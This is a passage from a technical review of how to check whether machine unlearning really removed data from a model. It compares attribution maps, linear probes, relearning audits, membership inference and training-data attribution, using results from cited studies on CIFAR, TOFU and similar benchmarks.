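In a deletion check, the first network would correspond to the original model and the second to the retrained one. The normal networks' maps match the ideal map almost as well as the first networks' maps do, so the first networks' scores alone don't show that the methods find the tag. On the dog images, plain gradient even gives the normal network a higher score. Guided Backpropagation has the highest score for both kinds of network in every dataset, which fits its failure in the randomisation tests. SSIM may understate the differences, because its score is an average over many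 windows, and the tag is so small that most of them contain only background. The share of attribution that falls on the tag might distinguish the networks better, but the study doesn't report it.

All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background. They also showed little sign of a problem when the test images had no tag. For three of the methods, the two networks' maps of such images had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42, which counts as weak on the paper's scale. But that difference isn't evidence of a tag, since two separately trained networks can differ for many other reasons.

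Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for deployment. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps did not clearly reject the defective classifier, even when warned about possible spurious signals. The only group that rejected it had been warned and saw scores from TCAV, which tests for a concept the user names. This is a reason to score maps numerically instead of judging them by eye.

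*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this result. It also compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some methods may detect shortcuts the user doesn't know about.

### Newer experiments with known markers

Attribution methods work better when the auditor knows where the marker is. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to associate a white square in the corner with the label "automobile". It was 98% accurate on marked test images and 63% accurate on clean ones. On marked images, the brightest point of the map fell inside the 5 × 5 pixel corner 96% of the time for a gradient saliency map and 100% for Grad-CAM. On clean images, it still fell there 56% of the time for gradient saliency and 92% for Grad-CAM, because the network had learned to use that corner.

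Grad-CAM doesn't always reveal a missing marker in this way. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network that had learned to rely on a red patch misclassified a sheep as a cow. The test photograph had no patch, so its Grad-CAM map couldn't highlight one. Tracing the error back to influential training images, and then to pixels within them, revealed the patch. In a deletion check, the auditor should therefore map images that contain the marker, even if such images will be rare in use.

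*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras, varying the proportion of watermarked images to change how strongly the networks depended on the watermark. It then ranked the watermark among 12 types of image segment. With a quarter of the images watermarked, the watermark's average rank was already about 2.3, although accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between watermarked and clean images. At the highest proportion, that difference was 50 points, but the rank had improved only to about 1.5. The rank therefore revealed the shortcut even when reliance was slight, but it changed little as reliance became total, so an auditor could not use it to tell how far a partial deletion had progressed.

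*Hide and Seek* (2026) attributes predictions to concepts instead of pixels. Its experiments added a coloured block for each class to a growing fraction of the training images, which made the networks rely less on real concepts and lowered their accuracy on clean images. Attribution to the real concepts fell as accuracy fell, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. None of three variants of a competing concept method tracked the fall in accuracy reliably on both datasets.

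### Bright regions that the model never learned

The strongest recent evidence of false alarms comes from Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photos. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos. In the second, it appeared on half of each. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks per version, using five data splits and five sets of starting weights.

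The first group of networks learned the watermark as a shortcut. Their score for separating cats from dogs (AUC × 100) fell from 92.3 to 79.0 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal. If attribution maps reflected what the networks had learned, the watermark should have been much brighter in this group's maps than in the others'.

Instead, it was bright in all three. Clark and colleagues used the ratio to area described earlier, dividing the average attribution per pixel on the watermark by that for the whole image. For all five methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, the ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was not. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether it had predicted the label or appeared equally in both classes during training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple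 edge detector, which ignores the network, gave similar results.

Reversing the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged. But two of the methods now gave the watermark less attribution than they gave the same area without it. Their maps evidently depended heavily on the raw pixel values.

The watermark's ratios were highest in the networks that had never trained on it. This is a serious problem for a deletion check, because a model retrained without the marked images has never trained on the watermark either. Suppose the ratio is 2.0 for the original model and 2.3 for the retrained one. An auditor who accepted any ratio up to the retrained model's would pass the original model unchanged. The auditor can avoid this by first confirming that the original model fails the test, as recommended for setting the threshold.

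This result is limited because Clark and colleagues took absolute values before comparing maps, which discards the signs that respond most to a network's weights. They also didn't test Grad-CAM, the method that Gao and colleagues used for the white square. Some of the attribution may also reflect a real response to the watermark. Networks that had never trained on the watermark scored 89.8 on clean images and 87.1 when half the images had it, so the watermark did affect their outputs. This is feature dependence under the definition used here, although no watermarked training record caused it.

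A similar dispute over definitions concerns suppressors, features that carry no information about the answer but help the model use another feature. Suppose one thermal pixel measures a van's heat plus the warmth of the day, and a second pixel, on the quay, measures only the warmth of the day. A model that subtracts the second from the first recovers the van's heat, so it depends on the quay pixel even though that pixel contains no van. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) treats attribution to such a feature as a false positive and presents PatternLocal, a method that reduces it. An auditor looking for feature dependence would want to keep that attribution, because changing the quay pixel changes the output.

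### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Planted features show how methods fail in particular networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average on the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

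The task is to decide from a feature's attribution how the model behaves near a given input, for instance whether small changes in the feature affect the output. The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour inside the neighbourhood with unrelated, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption. For any rule that decides from the attribution alone,

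specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Across all models, sensitivity is the lowest probability of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity is the lowest probability of reporting no dependence when there is none. No rule can guarantee better results than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

For example, if a model f has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution at input x = 1, with baseline 0, to equal f(1) − f(0).

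| Model | Near x = 1 | f(1) | f(0) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Rises with slope 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Flat | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but only B responds to small changes to the input. Models A and C behave identically near the input but have different attributions, because the model's behavior far from the input determines the score.

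The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image test required predictions about single pixels, which are harder than predictions about a whole region such as a person.

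The theorem does not rule out using attributions to answer narrower questions. The plain gradient provably gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes. If the auditor asks whether replacing the feature with its baseline value changes the output, the attributions in the table are exactly right, at 0 for A and B and 1 for C. With several features, interactions can still cause misses, as in the wheels and rider example.

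Querying the model directly also works. If the model's output can't change faster than a known rate L, n random queries within a distance δ never produce a false alarm, and they detect a change of at least ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of exposing the dependence, so five queries detect it with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%. The number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of features. For ten watermark pixels that can all vary, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are needed to detect the dependence more than 90% of the time. An auditor who only wants to know whether removing the whole watermark changes the model's output can compare each image with and without it, which takes two queries per image.

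Later methods try to work within this limit. *VARSHAP* (2025), for example, replaces the usual Shapley calculation with one based on how much the output varies near the input, so that the model's behaviour far from that input matters less.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit for strongly correlated features. When income and debt ratio carry much the same information, for example, retraining a credit model with a new seed can reverse which one it uses more. A ranking that is faithful to each model then has to reverse too, so it can't be stable across seeds. The only way to keep it stable is to leave the two features tied. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability.

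They recommend averaging attributions over at least 2.71 × σ²/Δ² separately trained models, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between two features' attributions and Δ is the true average of that difference. If σ is three times Δ, that means 25 models. An auditor can average over retrained models, but usually has only one unlearned model, whose ranking of correlated features may be due to its random seed. Adding up the attributions of the whole correlated group avoids having to rank its members.

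### When attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In a separate survey, 86% of responses described either resolving such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve them.

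They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. On photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels, so their rankings were essentially unrelated. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both score larger segments, had a correlation of 0.90. They may agree more because they score segments, or because both hide segments and fit a linear model to the results.

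The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, while the second divides the output among the features, which is why the model 3x₁ + x₂ had two legitimate answers.

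The choice of baseline can also change the result. Sarpong and Commey cite a case in which integrated gradients with a zero baseline and with an average baseline disagreed on the sign of most features' attributions. They argue that this is a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents one result as the only correct one. For a deletion check, disagreement between methods matters if it changes the verdict. If an unlearned model passes with integrated gradients but fails with occlusion, the auditor should report both results, because the model may no longer respond to the region in one sense but still respond to it in another.

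### Why a deletion check is an easier task

Most of these experiments test attribution on harder tasks than a deletion check. The users in the study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues had to judge whether a model was reliable, and some had no hint of what might be wrong with it. An auditor already knows which region to check and which class to explain. The paper recommends using attribution this way, to confirm a suspected, visible signal by mapping images that contain the signal and explaining the class associated with it.

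The auditor can also measure small differences by averaging over many images. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, the 2% of variation explained by training corresponds to a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations between networks that had learned the shortcut and those that had seen the watermark equally often in both classes. That difference is too small to see in a single map. With 1,000 images per network, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045 standard deviations, so the averages would differ by more than six standard errors, although averaging over images would not remove the variation between training runs. OSCAR, a method by Achara and colleagues, also tests a whole dataset instead of inspecting images one by one, using permutation tests.

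Comparing the unlearned model's map with a retrained model's helps because both maps come from the same image and method. If edges or bright pixels attract attribution in any network, they inflate both maps, and the comparison removes much of the effect. It can't remove the extra attribution that a retrained model gives to a marker it has never seen. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also still applies, since an unlearned and a retrained model could in principle have identical attributions and behave differently. But the theorem covers every model in a very large class, whereas the unlearned model comes from a known original through a known procedure.

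The auditor still needs to know how well the chosen method detects dependence in models like the one under audit. Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend a dry run on models that are certain to use a known feature. For a deletion check, the auditor could train one group of models with a planted feature, another without it, and a third in which unlearning has only partly removed it. The miss rate is the fraction of partly unlearned models that pass the check, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of models trained without the feature that fail it. These rates apply only to features about as visible and as predictive as the planted one.

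*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys research showing that a provider who controls the model can make its outputs or explanations look clean. The check therefore requires a cooperative provider or independent access to the model.

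## Confirming the result with tests inside the model

An attribution map measures how the input affects one output, so it can't show information that the network still computes but no longer uses. Suppose the last hidden layer of the harbour counter has two activations, h₁ for the number of vehicles and h₂ for the number of people, and the original model adds them. If the operator changes the output from h₁ + h₂ to h₁ alone, the attribution on people drops to zero. But h₂ still equals the number of people in every frame, and anyone with the weights can restore the old counter by changing one of them.

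This doesn't necessarily mean that the deletion failed. A counter retrained without people in its labels might also compute something like h₂, because it has to distinguish riders from bicycles. Results from tests inside the model, like saliency maps, therefore need to be compared with results from retrained models. Representation Unlearning Verification measures how much the activations changed, whereas the tests below measure what someone could still recover or infer from the unlearned model.

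### Linear probes and class centres

A linear probe shows whether a network's activations still separate the deleted class from the others. The auditor freezes the network, records its activations just before the last layer for both retained and deleted images, and trains a new linear classifier on them with the true labels. If the probe recognises new images of the deleted class, the activations still contain information about it. Nearest-class-centre classification is a simpler test in which the auditor averages the activations for each class and assigns each new image to the class with the closest average. Neither test uses the old last layer, so both can still detect the class when its output weights have been zeroed or its bias made strongly negative.

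In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on image classifiers after deleting one class. These are the percentages of test images from the deleted class that were classified correctly in each test.

| Model | CIFAR-10: output | Probe | Nearest centre | CIFAR-100: output | Probe | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
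| Retrained | 0 | 77.4 | 47.1 | 0 | 85.2 | 70.4 |
| SalUn | 0 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 0 | 77.8 | 85.6 |
| Random labels | 0 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 0 | 79.0 | 87.2 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 74.8 | 55.3 | 0.2 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 0 | 67.1 | 52.0 | 0 | 67.2 | 41.4 |

NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retained set. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere.

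The retrained row is the essential control because its networks never trained on the deleted class. The probe still scores 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 85.2% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 10% and 1%. The networks learn features such as edges, fur and wheels from the retained images, and the probe can combine these to recognise a new class. An auditor who expected a score near chance would therefore reject even a perfect deletion.

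On CIFAR-10, SalUn's probe score is 15 points above the retrained model's, which suggests that information from the deleted class remains. SCRUB and NegGrad+ score below the retrained model. On CIFAR-100, the probe can't show whether information from a single deleted class remains, because even the original model, with nothing deleted, scores lower than the retrained one and would pass.

The test becomes more informative when more classes are deleted, because a model can then learn fewer of the relevant features from the retained data. With ten classes of CIFAR-100 deleted, the probe scores 60.9% on the retrained model, 72.7% after SalUn and 75.9% on the original. On another dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, with 20 of the 200 classes deleted, the scores are 30.4%, 56.5% and 66.1%, in the same order.

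Gao, Unal and colleagues trace the gap between the model's output and the probe's results to the last layer. In a well-trained classifier, each class's output weights point in the same direction as that class's average activations. After unlearning, this still holds for the retained classes, but the weights for the deleted class point elsewhere. By updating only the last layer, the researchers confirmed that this mismatch is enough to hide a class. When they used random labels, accuracy fell to zero on the deleted CIFAR-10 class and was 93.4% on the others, although every activation was identical to the original model's.

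The paper's remedy ties each class's output weights to its average activations during unlearning, so the weights can't simply point away from those activations. Combined with the UNSIR method, it lowered the probe score on CIFAR-10 to 31.2%, which is 46 points below the retrained model's score. The paper presents this as an improvement on retraining, but by the definition used here, the gap makes the unlearned model easy to tell apart from a retrained one.

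### SalUn with randomly chosen weights

SalUn edits only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* tested whether this selection matters, using ten classes each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and three random seeds. Every version started from the same network and was trained the same way, except for which weights could be edited. The table gives the success rate of a class-centre attack that uses five images of the deleted class.

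| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn's selection of weights | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random selection of the same size | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| All weights editable | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Only early layers editable | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| Retrained | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, an equivalence test confirmed that the first three versions differ by less than five percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the attack's results varied too much between classes to confirm this, but a linear probe confirmed it. SalUn's choice of weights therefore made no detectable difference to how much of the class remained.

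The selections were also barely specific to the deleted class. For CIFAR-10, SalUn's selections for two different classes had an overlap of 0.397 (shared weights divided by weights in either selection). The overlap with a selection computed from retained data was 0.395, and chance would give 0.333. About 92% of the squared gradient on the forget set was in the later part of the network before SalUn selected any weights, so all three versions mostly changed the same layers.

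Comparing SalUn with the early-layer version, which froze those later layers, reveals a weakness of class-centre tests. The early-layer version still reduced the model's own accuracy on the deleted class to between 0% and 4%. On CIFAR-100, the class-centre attack succeeded 59.0% of the time after the early-layer version but only 25.5% after SalUn, the same rate as for the retrained model. An auditor relying on class centres would conclude that SalUn had matched retraining. However, the linear probe recognised the deleted class 92.5% of the time after SalUn and 92.2% after the early-layer version, compared with 87.4% for the retrained model. Changing the late layers had moved the class's centre without making the class harder to separate.

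The remaining gap of about five points may be partly due to training time. The original networks trained for 182 epochs and the retrained ones for only 40, so the retrained networks may have had less developed features.

### Relearning the deleted data

In a relearning test, the auditor trains the unlearned model on the forget set again and counts the epochs until its error is close to the original model's. Fast recovery suggests the old knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

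In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) deleted half the training images of one CIFAR-10 class and counted a model as recovered once its error was no more than 5% above the original. The retrained model took 17 epochs on average to recover, while the NegGrad+ model took one, even though NegGrad+ had been among the methods closest to retraining by accuracy and membership inference. SCRUB had not recovered after 30 epochs, which also differs from the retrained model but suggests excessive unlearning rather than leftover knowledge.

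The reference model can also relearn quickly. In a smaller experiment with five classes, the retrained model recovered an entire deleted class in one epoch. It had already seen that class, because Hsu and colleagues had first trained its starting network on all of CIFAR-10. Good general features speed up learning even in a model that has never seen the deleted class. An auditor can therefore conclude little from the number of epochs without knowing how the reference model was initialized.

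Relearning with real examples has a further problem, since the examples themselves teach the class. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, avoid this with an audit that uses no images until the final evaluation:

1. Generate random vectors of the same length as the activations that enter the last layer, and let that layer classify them.
2. For each retained class, keep the vectors that the layer assigns to it most confidently, with that class as their label.
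3. Take the vectors assigned least confidently, which probably lie near a boundary between classes, and label them as the deleted class.
4. Retrain only the last layer on these vectors, then measure its accuracy on real images of the deleted class.

The table gives average accuracy on the deleted class after the audit. Before it, none of these models averaged more than 8.4%.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
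|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 23.1% | 69.3% | 30.6% |
| SCRUB | 33.2% | 75.0% | 35.8% |
| SalUn | 80.9% | 35.7% | 22.8% |
| DELETE | 95.2% | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% |

Some models recognised the deleted class almost perfectly after training only on random vectors. But the retrained model also recovered a third or more of the images, and no method was close to it on all three datasets.

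Dehghani and colleagues combine recovery of the deleted class with any damage to the retained ones in a Relearning Score, the harmonic mean of R_r and R_f:

RS = 2R_rR_f / (R_r + R_f)

R_f is the gain in accuracy on the deleted class, and R_r is 1 minus the loss in accuracy on the retained classes. For DELETE on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the retained classes falls from 95.0% to 90.8%, so R_r is about 0.96. R_f is about 0.95, and together they give a score of about 0.96. The same calculation gives 0.49 for the retrained model, and the difference of 0.47 is the evidence of residual knowledge.

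The published excess scores are higher because each is the maximum over ten deleted classes, and that maximum tends to be positive even without any real difference. Plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 gets a maximum excess of 0.18, although its average accuracy after the audit (32.0%) is slightly below the retrained model's. An auditor should compare averages as well, or compute the same maximum for a second retrained model.

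The audit can also miss recoverable classes, so a recovery rate of 0% doesn't prove that the classes are gone. After DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 classes at once, the audit recovered 0% of their images, while an attack that used a few real images of the classes recovered 39%. When several classes are missing, the auditor has to guess which random vectors belong to which class, and a wrong guess can make the audit fail.

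### Slightly altered images

An unlearned model may match the retrained model on a deleted photograph but not on slightly altered copies of it. Hsu and colleagues call the excess recognition of such copies residual knowledge. For a deleted image x with label y, they measure

r = Pr[unlearned model answers y] / Pr[retrained model answers y]

over random copies of x within a small distance. If the unlearned model recognises 80 of 100 copies and the retrained model 64, then r = 1.25. They found residual knowledge in over 7% of the deleted CIFAR-10 images when the alteration had a size of about 0.03. Ordinary attribution maps can't reveal this if the auditor computes them only for the unaltered photographs.

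With random noise, models that were only trained further on the retained set kept ratios well above 1, much like the original model. The ratio fell below 1 after gradient ascent, which also made the model misclassify 61% of the deleted images, compared with 9% for the retrained model.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the retrained model rarely recognises the copies. Two successes against the retrained model's one give r = 2, and two against none give no finite value. Such low counts are common when a whole class has been deleted, so the test is better suited to deletions of individual records. Reporting the difference between the two probabilities avoids the problem.

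Hsu and colleagues also don't report a noise floor, so an auditor should count how many images show the same excess between two retrained models before interpreting a figure like 7%.

Two nearly indistinguishable models can still provably disagree close to a given input, because small steps in a space with many dimensions reach a large share of it. The proof assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, so it doesn't show how often two good classifiers disagree near real photographs.

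Hsu and colleagues altered images with random noise and with attacks that search for alterations likely to change the unlearned model's answer. They then gave the same altered images to the retrained model. The attacks target only the unlearned model, which makes the comparison unequal, so random noise is the fairer choice for a first test.

### Membership inference

Membership inference can detect individual records' influence on the model even when their saliency maps haven't changed. The auditor trains an attack to distinguish retained records from unseen ones using the model's confidence, then applies it to the deleted records.

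A successful deletion doesn't have to defeat the attack completely. When Hsu and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10, it classified only 22.5% of the deleted images as unseen by the retrained model and wrongly identified the rest as training images. The target for an unlearned model is therefore about 22.5%. The attack classified 0.07% of the deleted images as unseen by the original model and 18.2% as unseen after NegGrad+.

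The attack can fail entirely if the deleted records differ from the unseen ones used for comparison. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Llama 2 on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. The attack's AUC was 1.000 for the original model and a nearly perfect 0.997 for the retrained one, even though the retrained model had never seen the deleted texts. The attack was probably detecting a difference between the two sets of texts.

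On a second dataset, from which they deleted 400 abstracts of scientific papers, the attack worked as it should, with an AUC of 0.911 for the original model and 0.580 for the retrained one. SCRUB's AUC was 0.026. An attacker could reverse every guess and reach 0.974, so this low AUC is not evidence of good privacy. The deleted abstracts stood out because the model now assigned them unusually low probabilities.

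Gao, Unal and colleagues consider membership inference unsuitable when a whole class is deleted. The question in that case is whether anyone can recover the class, and a probe or a relearning audit measures this more directly.

### Training-data attribution

In principle, training-data attribution can detect influence that no map would show, such as deleted records that raise every prediction by half a unit. But its standard tool, the influence function, is easy to misread after unlearning. Consider again the model y = wx and the deleted record (3, 9). For squared error, the formula estimates the record's effect on w as x(y − wx)/H. Using H = 14 from the full data, this gives:

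| Model | w | Estimated influence of the deleted record |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.64 | 0.23 |
| Partly unlearned | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| Retrained | 2 | 0.64 |

The influence function's estimate for a deleted record rises as the record's actual influence disappears. The formula measures how much the model would change if it trained on the record now, and a model that has never seen an unusual record would change the most. An auditor who expected a score of zero would therefore reject a model retrained without the record. A safer check is to use influence functions on the original model to find the test inputs on which the deleted records mattered most, then compare the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on those inputs.

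Lu and colleagues use training-data attribution to carry out unlearning. Their method, DareU, applies when several owners have contributed data for fine-tuning a language model and one of them withdraws. They train a small classifier to estimate which owner's data a response draws on. Reinforcement learning then rewards the language model for responses that the classifier doesn't link to the departing owner, while another term in the training objective keeps the model's behaviour on the retained data close to the original model's.

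Forgetting was measured by how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1. On TOFU, the score fell from 0.908 to 0.407, close to the retrained model's 0.381. On the abstracts, it fell from 0.825 to 0.456, which closed 57% of the gap to the retrained model's 0.172.

DareU optimises the classifier's score, so a low score from that classifier proves little. Lu and colleagues therefore also scored the model with two attribution methods that they had not used in its training: a separate text classifier and a watermark made of invisible characters hidden in each owner's training texts.

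| Score on TOFU | Original | After DareU | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier used in training | 0.738 | 0.324 | 56% |
| Separate classifier | 0.820 | 0.423 | 48% |
| Watermark | 0.854 | 0.703 | 18% |

The DareU paper takes the lower scores as evidence of genuine unlearning and reports that lower attribution scores correlate with more unlearning. Results from the separate classifier show that DareU hadn't just exploited one classifier's quirks. However, both classifiers read only the wording of the response, so neither can detect knowledge that the model has learned not to express. The watermark score, which doesn't depend on the wording in the same way, fell much less. Without a score for the retrained model, we also can't tell how low the scores would fall after complete deletion.

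Membership inference gives a less favourable result. On the abstracts, DareU lowered the AUC from 0.911 to 0.880, only 9% of the way to the retrained model's 0.580. DareU changed the model's output much more than it removed the statistical traces of the training texts. Lu and colleagues caution that low attribution scores may not certify removal and advise users to verify it by other methods.

### Combining the map with the internal tests

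The auditor should choose the main internal test before seeing any results. If five independent tests each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one will do so for about 23% of successful deletions (1 − 0.95⁵). A linear probe is a reasonable main test for a deleted class, with a relearning audit as support. For individual records, membership inference with closely matched unseen records is more suitable.

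In the table below, "clean" means that the unlearned model's result falls within the range of the retrained models' results on a test that the original model fails.

| Map | Internal test | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | The tests found no trace of the deleted data | Report the smallest trace that each test could have detected, and add a different kind of test if the data are sensitive |
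| Clean | Not clean | The output no longer uses the information, but the network may still contain it | Inspect the last layer and run a relearning audit, then unlearn again in the earlier layers or retrain |
| Not clean | Clean | The map may be misleading, or the internal test may have missed something | Cover or replace the watched region and measure the output, then repeat the map with another attribution method and more retrained models |
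| Not clean | Not clean | The deletion was probably incomplete, or it went too far if the scores are below the retrained range | Reject the result, unlearn again or retrain, and repeat both checks on new test images |
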